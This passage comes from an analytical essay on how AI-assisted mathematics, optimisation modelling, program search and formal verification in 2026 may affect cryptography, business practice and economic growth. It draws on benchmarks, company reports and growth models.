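The evidence from October mostly concerns an earlier stage, in which experts understand a proof and improve on it. That stage has become very fast. OpenAI published its non-constructive proof of the 9/4 bound on 2 October. By 27 October, Shpilka had turned it into an algorithm in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026), and Pass published his own three days later. Pass says the main ideas are his, but he relied heavily on OpenAI's Codex to study the original proof and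 explore constructions, and it suggested one of the encoding steps. Another AI system, Aristotle, then wrote a formal version in a single run. It has about 3,600 lines, compared with about 20,700 for OpenAI's.

AI also helps people read badly written proofs. Aaronson quotes messages from his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for much of her career. She found OpenAI's proof impossible to read without AI. When she asked Astra to state two of the proof's central claims, it had to piece them together from statements scattered across the paper.

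Xie looked for reusable parts of the October proofs. AI models read the papers on 38 of the 372 problems, usually picked out up to three promising lemmas or constructions from each, and searched for earlier versions of them. This took less than a week. One lemma has already led to a further theorem. OpenAI had used the lemma to show that three-layer circuits must be very large to perform a certain task, and the new theorem extends this to any fixed number of layers. Xie chose the most famous problems, so the rest of the release may yield less.

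In all these cases, AI helped people get from one theorem to another theorem or a better algorithm. None of these results has yet reached a product, but two months would be a very short time for that. The closest evidence on that later stage is Schwartz's BootLoops project, but it used established methods rather than new theorems.

### Cryptography, where a theorem can matter at once

Cryptography is the main exception to these delays. Encryption and signature systems are secure only if the underlying mathematical problem is too hard for attackers to solve. Anyone who finds a fast enough way to solve it can use the method immediately, without building a factory or running a trial.

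Anthropic described such a case in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). HAWK was a system for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Its designers intended it to withstand quantum computers, and it was a candidate for a US standard. Experts had examined it for two years. In July 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves its key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

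Cryptographers measure key strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles the attacker's work. Cutting key strength from 128 bits to 64 therefore makes an attack about 18 billion billion times easier. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the discovery did no harm. If the attack had come ten years later, HAWK might have been protecting software updates and bank payments.

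Replacing a system in use can take years. In 2005 researchers published a theoretical attack on SHA-1, a standard function for producing digital fingerprints of files. Major web browsers didn't stop trusting it for website security until 2017, the same year other researchers first carried out a full attack. The attack also took years to become practical, which gave defenders time they might not have if AI can quickly improve a rough first method.

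Anthropic and OpenAI have since found more weaknesses and reported them to the US government. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) says that the National Security Agency also wanted any further work limited to a small team coordinating with it. The companies did not announce a pause in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December. They said that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

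Secrecy helps only while nobody else makes the same discovery. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* that no one can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She wants researchers to disclose weaknesses carefully but not to slow down. The HAWK attack supports her argument, since a government or a large criminal group could easily spend $100,000. Their main obstacle would be getting access to a model as capable as Anthropic's.

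## How businesses use mathematical models made by AI

Businesses seldom need new theorems. A factory planning its week, for example, needs a mathematical model of its operations, and the methods for solving such models are decades old. AI can therefore help a firm by writing the model or improving the programs the firm already runs, long before anyone finds a use for the theorems of 2026.

### From a business problem to a model

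An optimisation model describes a decision so that a computer can find the best plan within stated limits. Suppose a factory makes standard and premium paint.

1. **Choose the decisions.** The factory will make x tonnes of standard paint and y tonnes of premium paint a day.
2. **Write the goal.** A tonne of standard earns $3,000 and a tonne of premium earns $5,000, so the factory wants the largest possible 3x + 5y, in thousands of dollars.
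3. **Write the limits.** Customers buy at most 4 tonnes of standard (x ≤ 4) and 6 tonnes of premium (y ≤ 6). Both paints go through one mixer, which is available for 18 hours a day. Standard takes 3 hours a tonne and premium takes 2, so 3x + 2y ≤ 18.
4. **Solve.** A program called a solver finds the best x and y.
5. **Check.** Someone who knows the factory confirms that it can carry out the plan.

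The goal and limits here contain no powers or products of x and y, so the best plan can be found by comparing the five corners of the region of possible plans.

| Standard (x) | Premium (y) | Mixer hours | Profit ($ thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 3 | 18 | 27 |
| 2 | 6 | 18 | 36 |
| 0 | 6 | 12 | 30 |

The best plan is 2 tonnes of standard and 6 of premium, which earns $36,000. No plan can do better, because y is at most 6, so 3y is at most 18. Adding this to the mixer limit gives 3x + 5y ≤ 36. Solvers use the same kind of argument to prove that they have found the best plan for much larger models.

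Now suppose an AI writes the model from the manager's description and leaves out the mixer. The solver will return x = 4 and y = 6, for a profit of $42,000. That plan is the best one for the model, but the factory can't carry it out because the plan needs 24 hours of mixing.

If the model left out the limit x ≤ 4, the mistake would be harder to notice, because the solver would still recommend 2 and 6. It would matter only if the numbers in the problem changed. For example, if the profit on standard paint tripled to $9,000 a tonne, the faulty model would recommend making 6 tonnes of it, 2 more than customers will buy.

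### How well language models write the models

Writing these models usually takes an expert. *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that 81% of users in a survey by Gurobi, which sells a leading solver, held advanced degrees. If an AI could reliably write the models from a manager's description, many more firms could use optimisation.

Most tests give the AI a written problem, run the model it writes and compare the result with a known answer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers*, ran seven such tests on five leading language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. These are the results for four of the tests:

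| Test | Typical problem | Correct on the first try |
|---|---|---|
| NL4Opt | Short exercise, like the paint factory | 90–96% |
| MAMO ComplexLP | Undergraduate exercise | 81–93% |
| IndustryOR | Case from industry, with all the numbers in the text | 63–67% |
| MIPLIB-NL | Full-size industrial problem, with data in separate files | 28–41% |

To create MIPLIB-NL, experts wrote descriptions of the problems behind real industrial models, which had between a thousand and a million variables. Good results on short exercises, such as those in NL4Opt, are weak evidence of performance on such problems. One smaller AI model, trained specially for optimisation, got 98% on NL4Opt but 1.4% on MIPLIB-NL.

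The bottom row probably understates how useful the leading models are. Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it was within one part in a million of the best possible value. A delivery plan 0.1% longer than the shortest one would fail, though most firms would be happy to use it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also since released stronger models.

AI models do worse when a problem looks like a textbook exercise but isn't one. *Opti-Agent-Bench* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents nine tasks in the language of managers instead of mathematicians. In one, a workshop cuts rolls of material to order. Wasted material is the workshop's least important concern, although the task resembles the textbook "cutting-stock" problem, where the aim is to minimize waste. Orders arrive throughout the day with deadlines of 50 or 70 minutes, and each trip to fetch or return a roll takes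 30 minutes. A good plan briefly holds some orders back so that three orders for the same material can share one trip. An AI that applies the textbook method handles each order as it arrives, and often needs two or three times as many trips.

Fu and colleagues tested five AI models. The best, Claude Sonnet 4, scored about 2.9 out of 5 overall but only about 1.65 for the correctness of its mathematical models. The AI models were better at coding their own formulations than at choosing the right formulation. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from 2025, so current AI models would probably do better.

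Newer models show a similar pattern. *OR-License* (2026) sorts the errors that eleven models made in complete optimisation projects. Coding and delivery was the largest category for only two models. Wrong or missing limits made up 42.7% of Claude Opus 5's errors, while 69% of Grok 4.6's errors concerned the goal or the handling of uncertainty.

### Errors in the tests

Some of the models' apparent mistakes are actually errors in the tests. Xiao and colleagues had 11 experts check seven collections of problems for errors. At least 26% of the problems in NL4Opt and at least 54% of those in IndustryOR had faults, including contradictory descriptions, missing numbers and wrong official answers. Physicists found similar faults in the best-known physics tests.

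Researchers have since corrected many of the problems. For *OptiMind* (2025), specialists reviewed several test sets four times in a month and published their corrections. But some faults may remain. The five leading models in Zhang and colleagues' study scored within four points of one another on IndustryOR, possibly because roughly a third of the questions are ambiguous or have wrong answers.

Faulty answers do more damage in training, where they reward an AI for writing the wrong mathematical model. Training sets are far too large for people to check by hand, and *OptiMind* warns that even strong AI models make too many mistakes to do the checking reliably.

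The opposite error, marking a wrong model correct, is harder to detect. *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (2026) describes four AI-written models that misrepresented the problem but happened to produce the right number. The paint model without the limit x ≤ 4 would pass for the same reason.

### Searching for better programs

A firm that already has a working program can ask an AI to improve it. In program search, a language model proposes changes to the code, an automatic evaluator scores the results, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system from 2023, used this method to make discoveries about the cap set problem in combinatorics.

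Its successor, AlphaEvolve, can change whole programs instead of single functions. As *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes, it imitates natural selection, much like symbolic regression, but its language models can use programming knowledge to choose a change.

People still set up the search. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a programmer supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores each new version. AlphaEvolve keeps only correct, high-scoring programs but preserves some variety so that the search doesn't narrow too early to one idea.

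Google has used the results in its own business. The first three rows below come from Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), and the last two from its *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of the system's first year.

| Where | What AlphaEvolve improved | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | The rule for assigning jobs to machines | Recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing power |
| AI training | The way a large matrix multiplication is split up | Made that step 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1% |
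| AI chips | An arithmetic circuit with unnecessary bits | Google put the change into a forthcoming chip |
| Spanner, a database | The rule for reorganising stored data | Cut extra writing to storage by 20% |
| Compilers | The way software is translated for machines | Cut the storage software needs by nearly 9% |

The data-centre result is the most convincing because Google had been using the new rule for more than a year when it reported the result. In a fleet of a million machines, 0.7% is equivalent to 7,000 extra machines.

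In the training result, a step that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time. If this shortened the whole training run by 1%, the step must have taken up only about 5% of the run. Amdahl's law therefore limits the overall gain in data centres, as it does in laboratories. Unlike the new exponent for matrix multiplication, this improvement works on matrices of a practical size.

### AlphaEvolve outside Google

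Google began selling AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026. The announcement, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026), includes reports from early users. FM Logistic improved its warehouse routes by 10.4%, Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest AI models, and the retailer Coolblue reduced the error in its sales forecasts by more than 5%.

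Percentages like these don't show how much money a firm saved. FM Logistic's shorter routes save over 15,000 kilometres a year, or about 41 kilometres a day, which helps the warehouse but hardly transforms the business.

Much of the skill lies in designing the score. Coolblue's score covers forecasts for the next seven days and the next 28, and it penalises low forecasts heavily because the company wants to avoid running out of stock. A firm with expensive storage might penalise high forecasts more heavily instead. Schrödinger, which makes software for drug discovery, scored programs mainly on speed. According to Google Cloud, each program also had to pass a full set of tests, because otherwise the search could have produced faster software that gave wrong results. The resulting software ran about four times as fast.

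Google chose these customers to help sell the product, so their results are probably better than average. The announcement omits how many firms tried AlphaEvolve without success and how much the customers' own engineers could have gained without it in the same time. Still, it names the firms and gives specifics for many of the gains, so it is better evidence than a forecast of what AI might do for business.

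The method also needs a score that a computer can calculate quickly. Klarna's search went through nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks, about 12 an hour. No firm could test pricing policies on real customers at that rate. Even for software, people make the final decision. Dmitrii Batkovich of JetBrains, which makes tools for programmers, says "engineers still own the benchmark, review, and release decision".

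### What the AI mathematics companies sell

Harmonic, Axiom Math and Math Inc. build AI systems that write formal proofs. Their best-known results are in pure mathematics, but the most obvious product to sell to businesses is software that a computer has proved correct.

A proof can cover every possible input to a function, even when there are too many to test. A function with two 32-bit inputs has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible combinations, and a computer testing a billion a second would need 585 years to try them all.

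Harmonic's *Aristotle*, which also formalised Pass's matrix multiplication algorithm, does this for the programming language C and the chip-design language Verilog. For software, an ordinary program without AI first translates the code into Lean. The user then describes a property in English, such as "the response is never longer than the request", and Aristotle writes it as a theorem and searches for a proof. (A server that broke this rule caused Heartbleed, a security flaw discovered in 2014.) Aristotle reports whether the property is proved, false or unresolved, and if it is false, supplies an input that makes the code fail.

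Tensordyne, a chip company, uses Harmonic's Aristotle to check its designs, and Harmonic says Aristotle found bugs in them that appear only after 110,000 clock cycles. An engineer at DIII-D, a US fusion research facility, says Aristotle recreated an algorithm from the facility's control system in four hours, using a research paper and a 254-word prompt, then proved the C code safe. Both accounts are on Harmonic's own website, and neither includes an estimate of how much the work saved.

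Axiom's main achievement, formalising the classification of finite simple groups, is a demonstration for mathematicians. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, producing about 43.1 million lines of Lean. Math Inc. is best known for Gauss, an agent that helped formalise a strong version of the prime number theorem in 2025. Managing such long proofs could be valuable to a chipmaker or a bank, but neither project is evidence that such companies are paying for it.

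These companies also face competition from the large AI laboratories. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. Work like this used to take experts years. Now that it takes less effort, verified software could become much more common.

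As in mathematics, a proof covers only the statement someone wrote down. If the paint model leaves out the mixer, Aristotle could prove that the scheduling program is correct, but the program's plan would still be impossible to carry out.

### Poor data and disputed goals

Many firms don't have the clean data that the paint example assumes. The mixer's speed may be in one spreadsheet and its repair dates in another, and next month's demand is unknown. *NLData2Opt* (Liu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) imitated these conditions by moving the numbers into separate tables. The AI had to ignore misleading columns, calculate missing values from others or forecast them from past records.

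No AI model averaged above 0.77 out of 1 on any version of the task. Random extra columns did little harm at first, but scores fell when the researchers added columns that resembled the right ones, as a table of last year's mixing times might. Some AI models also forecast a value correctly but then failed to use it in the mathematical model.

Even 0.77 may overstate the models' ability, because Liu and colleagues gave partial credit for getting close to the right profit. The impossible paint plan would score 0.83, because its profit of 42 is one-sixth higher than the correct 36. But the researchers gave each model only one attempt per problem, while a firm could let an AI run its code and correct it.

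Training can reduce the problem. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model by rewarding correct answers. Its score on MIPLIB-NL rose from 7.7% to 16.8% when all the training problems had their data in the text, and to 23.6% when the training also included versions with the data in separate files. These gains came from training directly on optimisation rather than from skills learned on proofs.

Businesses can sometimes use records of past decisions to build a model when they lack the rules for one. The chemicals company BASF tried several times to model its supply network with fixed rules and failed each time. Goetz Krabbe, its head of global supply chain, says in Google's announcement that AlphaEvolve produced an accurate model from the company's data, including its staff's daily decisions. A model that copies people's decisions will also copy their mistakes, but the firm can use it as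 a starting point and improve it.

Sometimes managers disagree about the goal. At the paint factory, the sales manager might insist on making all 4 tonnes of standard paint to please an important customer. The mixer would then have time for only 3 tonnes of premium, and profit would fall by $9,000 a day, from $36,000 to $27,000. The managers can use the model to calculate this cost, but they have to decide whether pleasing the customer is worth it.

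### Catching a wrong model

When a solver reports that a plan is optimal, the plan is guaranteed to be optimal only for the mathematical model the solver was given. *Right Answers, Costly Models* (2026) reports that five AI models trained for optimisation wrote 458 programs for which the solver reported an optimal answer, and 166 of those answers (36.2%) were wrong. The AI models were weak, with the best solving only 24% of the tasks, so the proportion should be lower for leading ones. But a manager looking at a single plan could not tell from the solver's message whether it was wrong.

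People who use the plans can often spot what is missing. *TACIT* (2026), which came out of an internship at Microsoft Research, studies how to repair a model from users' corrections. This is harder than it sounds, because one correction can have many explanations. If the foreman changes the impossible plan from 4 tonnes of standard paint to 2, the AI could explain the change with any of three limits:

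| Possible missing limit | Plan today | Plan if premium is limited to 4.5 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 2 | x = 2, y = 6 | x = 2, y = 4.5 |
| x + y ≤ 8 | x = 2, y = 6 | x = 3.5, y = 4.5 |
| 3x + 2y ≤ 18 | x = 2, y = 6 | x = 3, y = 4.5 |

A second correction, on a day when the factory can sell less premium paint, would distinguish between them, but asking the foreman why he changed the plan would be quicker. *TACIT* likewise argues that a repair should have a clear real-world meaning, so that users can check it. "The mixer runs for 18 hours" has such a meaning, but a strange formula that happens to reproduce the foreman's choices does not.

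### When rivals adapt

Competitors, unlike the paint factory's mixer, change their behaviour when a business adopts a new plan. Suppose two shops each sell 100 of the same item a day at $10. Each item costs them $6, so each shop makes a daily profit of $400. One shop's AI learns from past sales that a price of $9 would attract 60 of the other's customers, raising profit to 160 × $3 = $480. If the rival then matches the price, each shop goes back to selling 100 and earns $300. The AI's model described the customers accurately but treated the rival's price as fixed.

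Patterns in share returns can become less profitable once investors know about them. In 2016 David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff examined 97 patterns that academics had used to predict share returns. After publication, the profits from trading on them were 58% lower than in the original studies. McLean and Pontiff estimated that luck in the original results explained at most 26 percentage points of the fall, and they attributed the rest to investors who had read the research. An AI that finds such patterns faster may also make them disappear faster, especially if competing funds use the same AI.

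This objection is much weaker for savings inside a firm. FM Logistic's warehouse routes stay shorter even if every competitor adopts AlphaEvolve, and Google's data centres still recover their 0.7%. But a firm may lose its advantage, since competition can force it to pass the savings on to customers through lower prices.

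## How much the economy could gain

When a firm cuts a cost, the effect on national output depends on how much the whole country spends on the same thing. Economists use several methods to estimate the change in total output from savings inside firms. Their estimates for AI range from a gain of less than 1% over ten years to incomes that become infinite before 2060, at least in the equations.

### Adding up savings task by task

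Task-based accounting estimates the gain by multiplying the share of costs that AI affects by the average saving. If call centres make up 1% of a country's costs and AI makes them 30% cheaper, the country can produce about 0.3% more with the same people and machines. Economists call this a rise in total factor productivity (TFP). The rule behind this calculation, Hulten's theorem, works for small changes in an economy that otherwise stays the same.

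In 2024 the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu used this method to estimate what AI would add over ten years. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, break his calculation into four numbers:

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.007, or 0.7%

About 19.9% of tasks, by value, are exposed to AI, and using it would be profitable for 23% of those. AI saves 27% of the labour cost of these tasks, and labour makes up 57% of their total cost. AI would therefore add only 0.07 percentage points to growth each year.

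Aghion and Bunel used Acemoglu's formula with different inputs. His estimate that AI would be profitable for 23% of exposed tasks came from a study of computer vision at the prices of the time. If computing costs keep falling by 22% a year, that share would rise to about half within ten years. Aghion and Bunel also chose a broader measure of exposure (60%) and a larger average saving (40%). They estimate a gain of 6.8% over ten years, almost ten times Acemoglu's figure. Other defensible inputs gave them anything from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, so the result depends heavily on the choice of inputs.

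Newer estimates are mostly higher than Acemoglu's. Three OECD economists expect 0.3 to 0.9 points a year, according to their abstract, quoted in himaginary's *奇跡か伝説か?* (2025). Anthropic first estimated 1.8 points. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that the company cut this to between 1.0 and 1.2 after allowing for tasks that Claude fails at, and that allowing for bottlenecks reduces it further. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) gives the highest estimate, about 20% over the decade.

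| Estimate | Extra growth a year (points) | Extra output after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | 0.7% |
| OECD economists | 0.3–0.9 | 3–9% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 | 7% |
| Anthropic, allowing for failures | 1.0–1.2 | 10–13% |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | 1.8 | 20% |

(Anthropic's figures are for output per hour of work, which isn't quite the same as TFP.)

The bottom row is probably too high. It assumes better models keep cutting the time a task takes by 8% a year, so halfway through the decade workers are 175% more productive at the affected tasks. Multiplying 19.9% by 175% and 57% gives the published result, which suggests the calculation leaves out whether using AI is profitable. It also uses the rise in productivity where the formula requires a saving, which cannot exceed 100%. Someone who is 175% more productive finishes in 36% of the time, a saving of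 64%. Using 64% in the formula gives a gain of about 7%.

Mathematics has almost no importance in task-based accounting. If research mathematics makes up 0.01% of a country's costs, making it free would raise output by about 0.01%. New theorems could transform the economy only through the ideas they lead to, and Aghion and Bunel leave the production of ideas out of their estimate.

### Growth from ideas

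An idea can raise output everywhere, because any number of people can use it at once. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed what became a standard equation for this:

new ideas per year = L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the stock of ideas, and L is research effort. A λ below 1 means doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output, for instance because some duplicate one another's work. A positive β means ideas get harder to find. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, L^λ/A^β, which falls as ideas accumulate unless research effort keeps rising. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the US has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth steady.

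AI could change this because better ideas about AI produce AI systems that are better at research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when this loop accelerates. Suppose the stock of ideas about AI rises by 1% while the numbers of human researchers and chips stay the same. Progress accelerates if the yearly flow of new ideas then rises by more than 1%, and slows down if it rises by less, even if the AI systems are very capable.

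In this example, the first doubling of the stock takes 12 months:

| Rise in new ideas for each 1% rise in the stock | First doubling | Second | Third | Eleventh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 12 months | 12.9 | 13.8 | 24 |
| 1% | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.2% | 12 months | 10.4 | 9.1 | 3 |

In the bottom row, the equations imply infinitely many doublings in less than eight years. That can't happen, so something the equations leave out would have to stop the doublings, though a great deal could change first.

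Cunningham and colleagues estimate which row describes AI today. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has made it 9% more productive since coding agents appeared. That is below the threshold, but the figure has been rising, and they don't rule out that it will reach 15% soon.

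A shortage of computing power could stop the loop, because AI researchers need chips to run experiments and more ideas don't produce more chips. Automated researchers may also have to wait for one another's results. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* objects that the standard models assume any number of researchers can work side by side, and that each doubling of their number speeds up progress by the same proportion. A million copies of a good mathematician would still have to wait if step two of a proof depended on step one. The article nevertheless concludes that automating research would probably produce a technological explosion.

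*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds a second loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the odds that each of three loops could sustain acceleration on its own, at about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip designs and 80% for producing more chips. These odds are the writers' own judgements. Making more chips also requires factories as well as ideas.

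AI progress might also speed up only in the work that AI already does best. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow skills, which help to improve algorithms, from broad skills, which raise output. They think progress could plausibly speed up in tasks that are easy to check, including much of mathematics and coding, while the rest of the economy benefits unevenly. If skills transfer poorly, so that training on proofs does little for medicine or law, even very rapid progress in mathematics could leave most of the economy unchanged.

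### Weak links

Some tasks can't replace one another. A drug company with unlimited chemistry and no clinical trials has nothing to sell. Suppose output depends on two inputs, calculation (a) and laboratory work (b), and equals their harmonic mean, 2/(1/a + 1/b):

| Calculation | Laboratory work | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.82 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.998 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2 |
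| 2 | 2 | 2 |

Unlimited calculation only doubles output, which is no better than doubling both inputs. The same arithmetic limits how much AI can speed up a single research project when it does only part of the work.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply this idea to the whole US economy. If AI supplies unlimited amounts of tasks that now make up a share s of costs, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

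(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily some tasks can make up for a shortage of others. The harmonic mean is the case where σ is 1/2, and if s is also 1/2, the formula gives 2, as in the table. When σ reaches 1, an unlimited supply of any one task makes output unlimited too.

| σ | Gain from unlimited software (2% of the economy) | Gain from unlimited cognitive work (a third of the economy) |
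|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

With the σ of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use, a machine that could do all the work now done at a computer would raise the country's output by less than a fifth. With a σ of 0.7, it would raise output to about 2.6 times its present level. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously economists take such bottlenecks.

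The formula holds everything else fixed, which is hard to believe because unlimited software would surely help engineers design robots for some of the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti therefore also build a model in which automation produces ideas that lead to more automation. They base it on history, using ChatGPT's Deep Research to estimate which tasks machines took over and when, a step they call "heroic". They find that if the set of automated tasks had stayed fixed from 1950, private business would have lost 87% of its later TFP growth. Giving machines more tasks raised growth this much because machines improve much faster than people do.

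If AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would otherwise have been. If every industry instead improves as fast as computers have, growth starts at 4.2%, approaches 10% by 2040 and becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. If such tasks, which might include running a kindergarten class or calming a patient with dementia at night, made up 5% of costs, unlimited automation of everything else would multiply output by about 3.6. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks.

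Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Similarly, people still chose nearly all the problems for the proofs of 2026.

The best reply is that weak links matter less if AI removes them quickly. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads fast enough. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects automation to come sooner than Jones does, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The two sides mostly disagree about how long people will remain necessary, and data from the last 70 years provide little evidence about that.

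### Broad automation instead of research

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that most of AI's economic value would come from research. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they start with official estimates that private research and development (R&D) added about 0.2 percentage points a year to US productivity growth from 1988 to 2022, and they add the same amount for public research. Output per hour grew by about 1.9% a year over that period, so R&D accounts for only about a fifth of the growth. More and better equipment accounts for about half, and the rest comes from things like better management and learning on the job.

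The country also spends about 20 times as much on other labour as on research labour, so a company that can automate work should earn more by automating ordinary jobs than research. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) supports part of this from theory. It finds that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, because machines could then make more machines, while automating research alone might not.

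Erdil and Barnett also think that research is harder to automate than it looks. They list 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judge that only six can be done with abstract reasoning alone, including just one of the five most important. An AI that could handle toxic samples, run a study and coordinate a team could already do most other jobs, so they expect AI to disrupt ordinary work before it takes over science.

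AI later reached the top of mathematics while most people still had their jobs. This order fits the argument better than it first appears to, because mathematics involves less physical work than any other research field. Erdil and Barnett had in mind research much more like biology and chemistry, which depend far more on laboratory work.

Their figure of one-fifth is probably too low. Firms buy more equipment partly because new ideas make equipment worth buying. If R&D raises TFP by 0.4 points a year, and the stock of equipment grows along with output, a standard growth model gives about 0.67 points a year of extra growth in output per hour, or 35% of the 1.9%. The historical data also come only from times when trained researchers were scarce, so we can't tell from them what a thousand times as many would have found.

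Research on AI itself could bring gains faster than ordinary research or ordinary work. It needs chips and electricity but not trials on patients, and an AI company can use a better model in its own research as soon as the model is ready. Erdil and Barnett counter that the computing power used for experiments and the efficiency of AI software have both grown three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that each depends on the other. They calculate that if researchers and experiments are only about as interchangeable as labour and machinery in US factories (a σ of about 0.7), a feedback loop of software improvements alone would stop before efficiency had risen tenfold. They admit that nobody has a good estimate of σ for AI research.

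### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the economic effects to take decades. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes three stages, which are inventing a method, building products with it, and the slow process of organisations changing how they work. Better models speed up the first stage much more than the last. They give the example of a tool that hospitals used to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests, but missed two-thirds of the cases when outside researchers checked it. Failures like this make hospitals justifiably cautious.

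Electricity is the usual precedent. Aghion and Bunel describe how early factories used it to turn the central shaft that water had turned before, so machines still had to stand in rows beside it. In the 1910s, small motors let each machine run without the shaft. Factory owners could then arrange machines in the order the work required, which led to the assembly line. The gains came about thirty years after the invention.

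The same history can support a much earlier date. Aghion and Bunel count from the 1990s, when AI began to learn from data instead of following written rules, and conclude that the thirty years are nearly over. They also estimate the size of the gain from past technologies. If AI matched the electricity wave of the 1920s, it would raise annual productivity growth by 1.3 percentage points. If it matched computers and the internet, the increase would be 0.8 points.

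Firms may also need to rearrange less for AI than they did for electric motors. A firm can email a task to an AI agent, much as it would to a remote worker, without changing its building. This works for tasks that one person can hand to another, but less well where the law requires a doctor's signature or where nobody has written down how the job is done.

### The productivity figures for 2026

US productivity is rising quickly. Output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, or about 1.2% within the quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December. This was the fastest pace since 2020. Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019.

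If AI had caused all of that difference, it would be adding 0.8 percentage points a year, around the middle of the task-based estimates. But the faster period began three years before ChatGPT came out, and the 2.3% rate is close to the 2.2% average since 1947. Manufacturing productivity has hardly grown.

GSFM's *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth* (2026), a note from an asset manager, offers another explanation. Productivity is output divided by hours worked, so it rises when output grows while firms hire few people. Much of the recent growth in GDP has come from investment in AI, such as data centres, which adds to output but needs little labour. Productivity can therefore rise because companies are building AI, whether or not AI helps anyone work better.

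The data are also too noisy to reveal a small effect. A month earlier, Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) had reported a first estimate of 3.6% for the quarter. The revision raised growth over the whole year to 2.4%, from 2.1% in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That change is four times as large as the yearly effect Acemoglu predicted.

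Surveys and payroll records suggest that AI use has grown faster than its measured economic effects. In one set of surveys, the share of firms using AI rose from 61% to 71% between early 2025 and early 2026, yet many managers reported no change in sales per employee over the previous three years. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had only small effects on earnings and hours, according to *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026). Their study dates from 2025, so it doesn't cover the agents released since.

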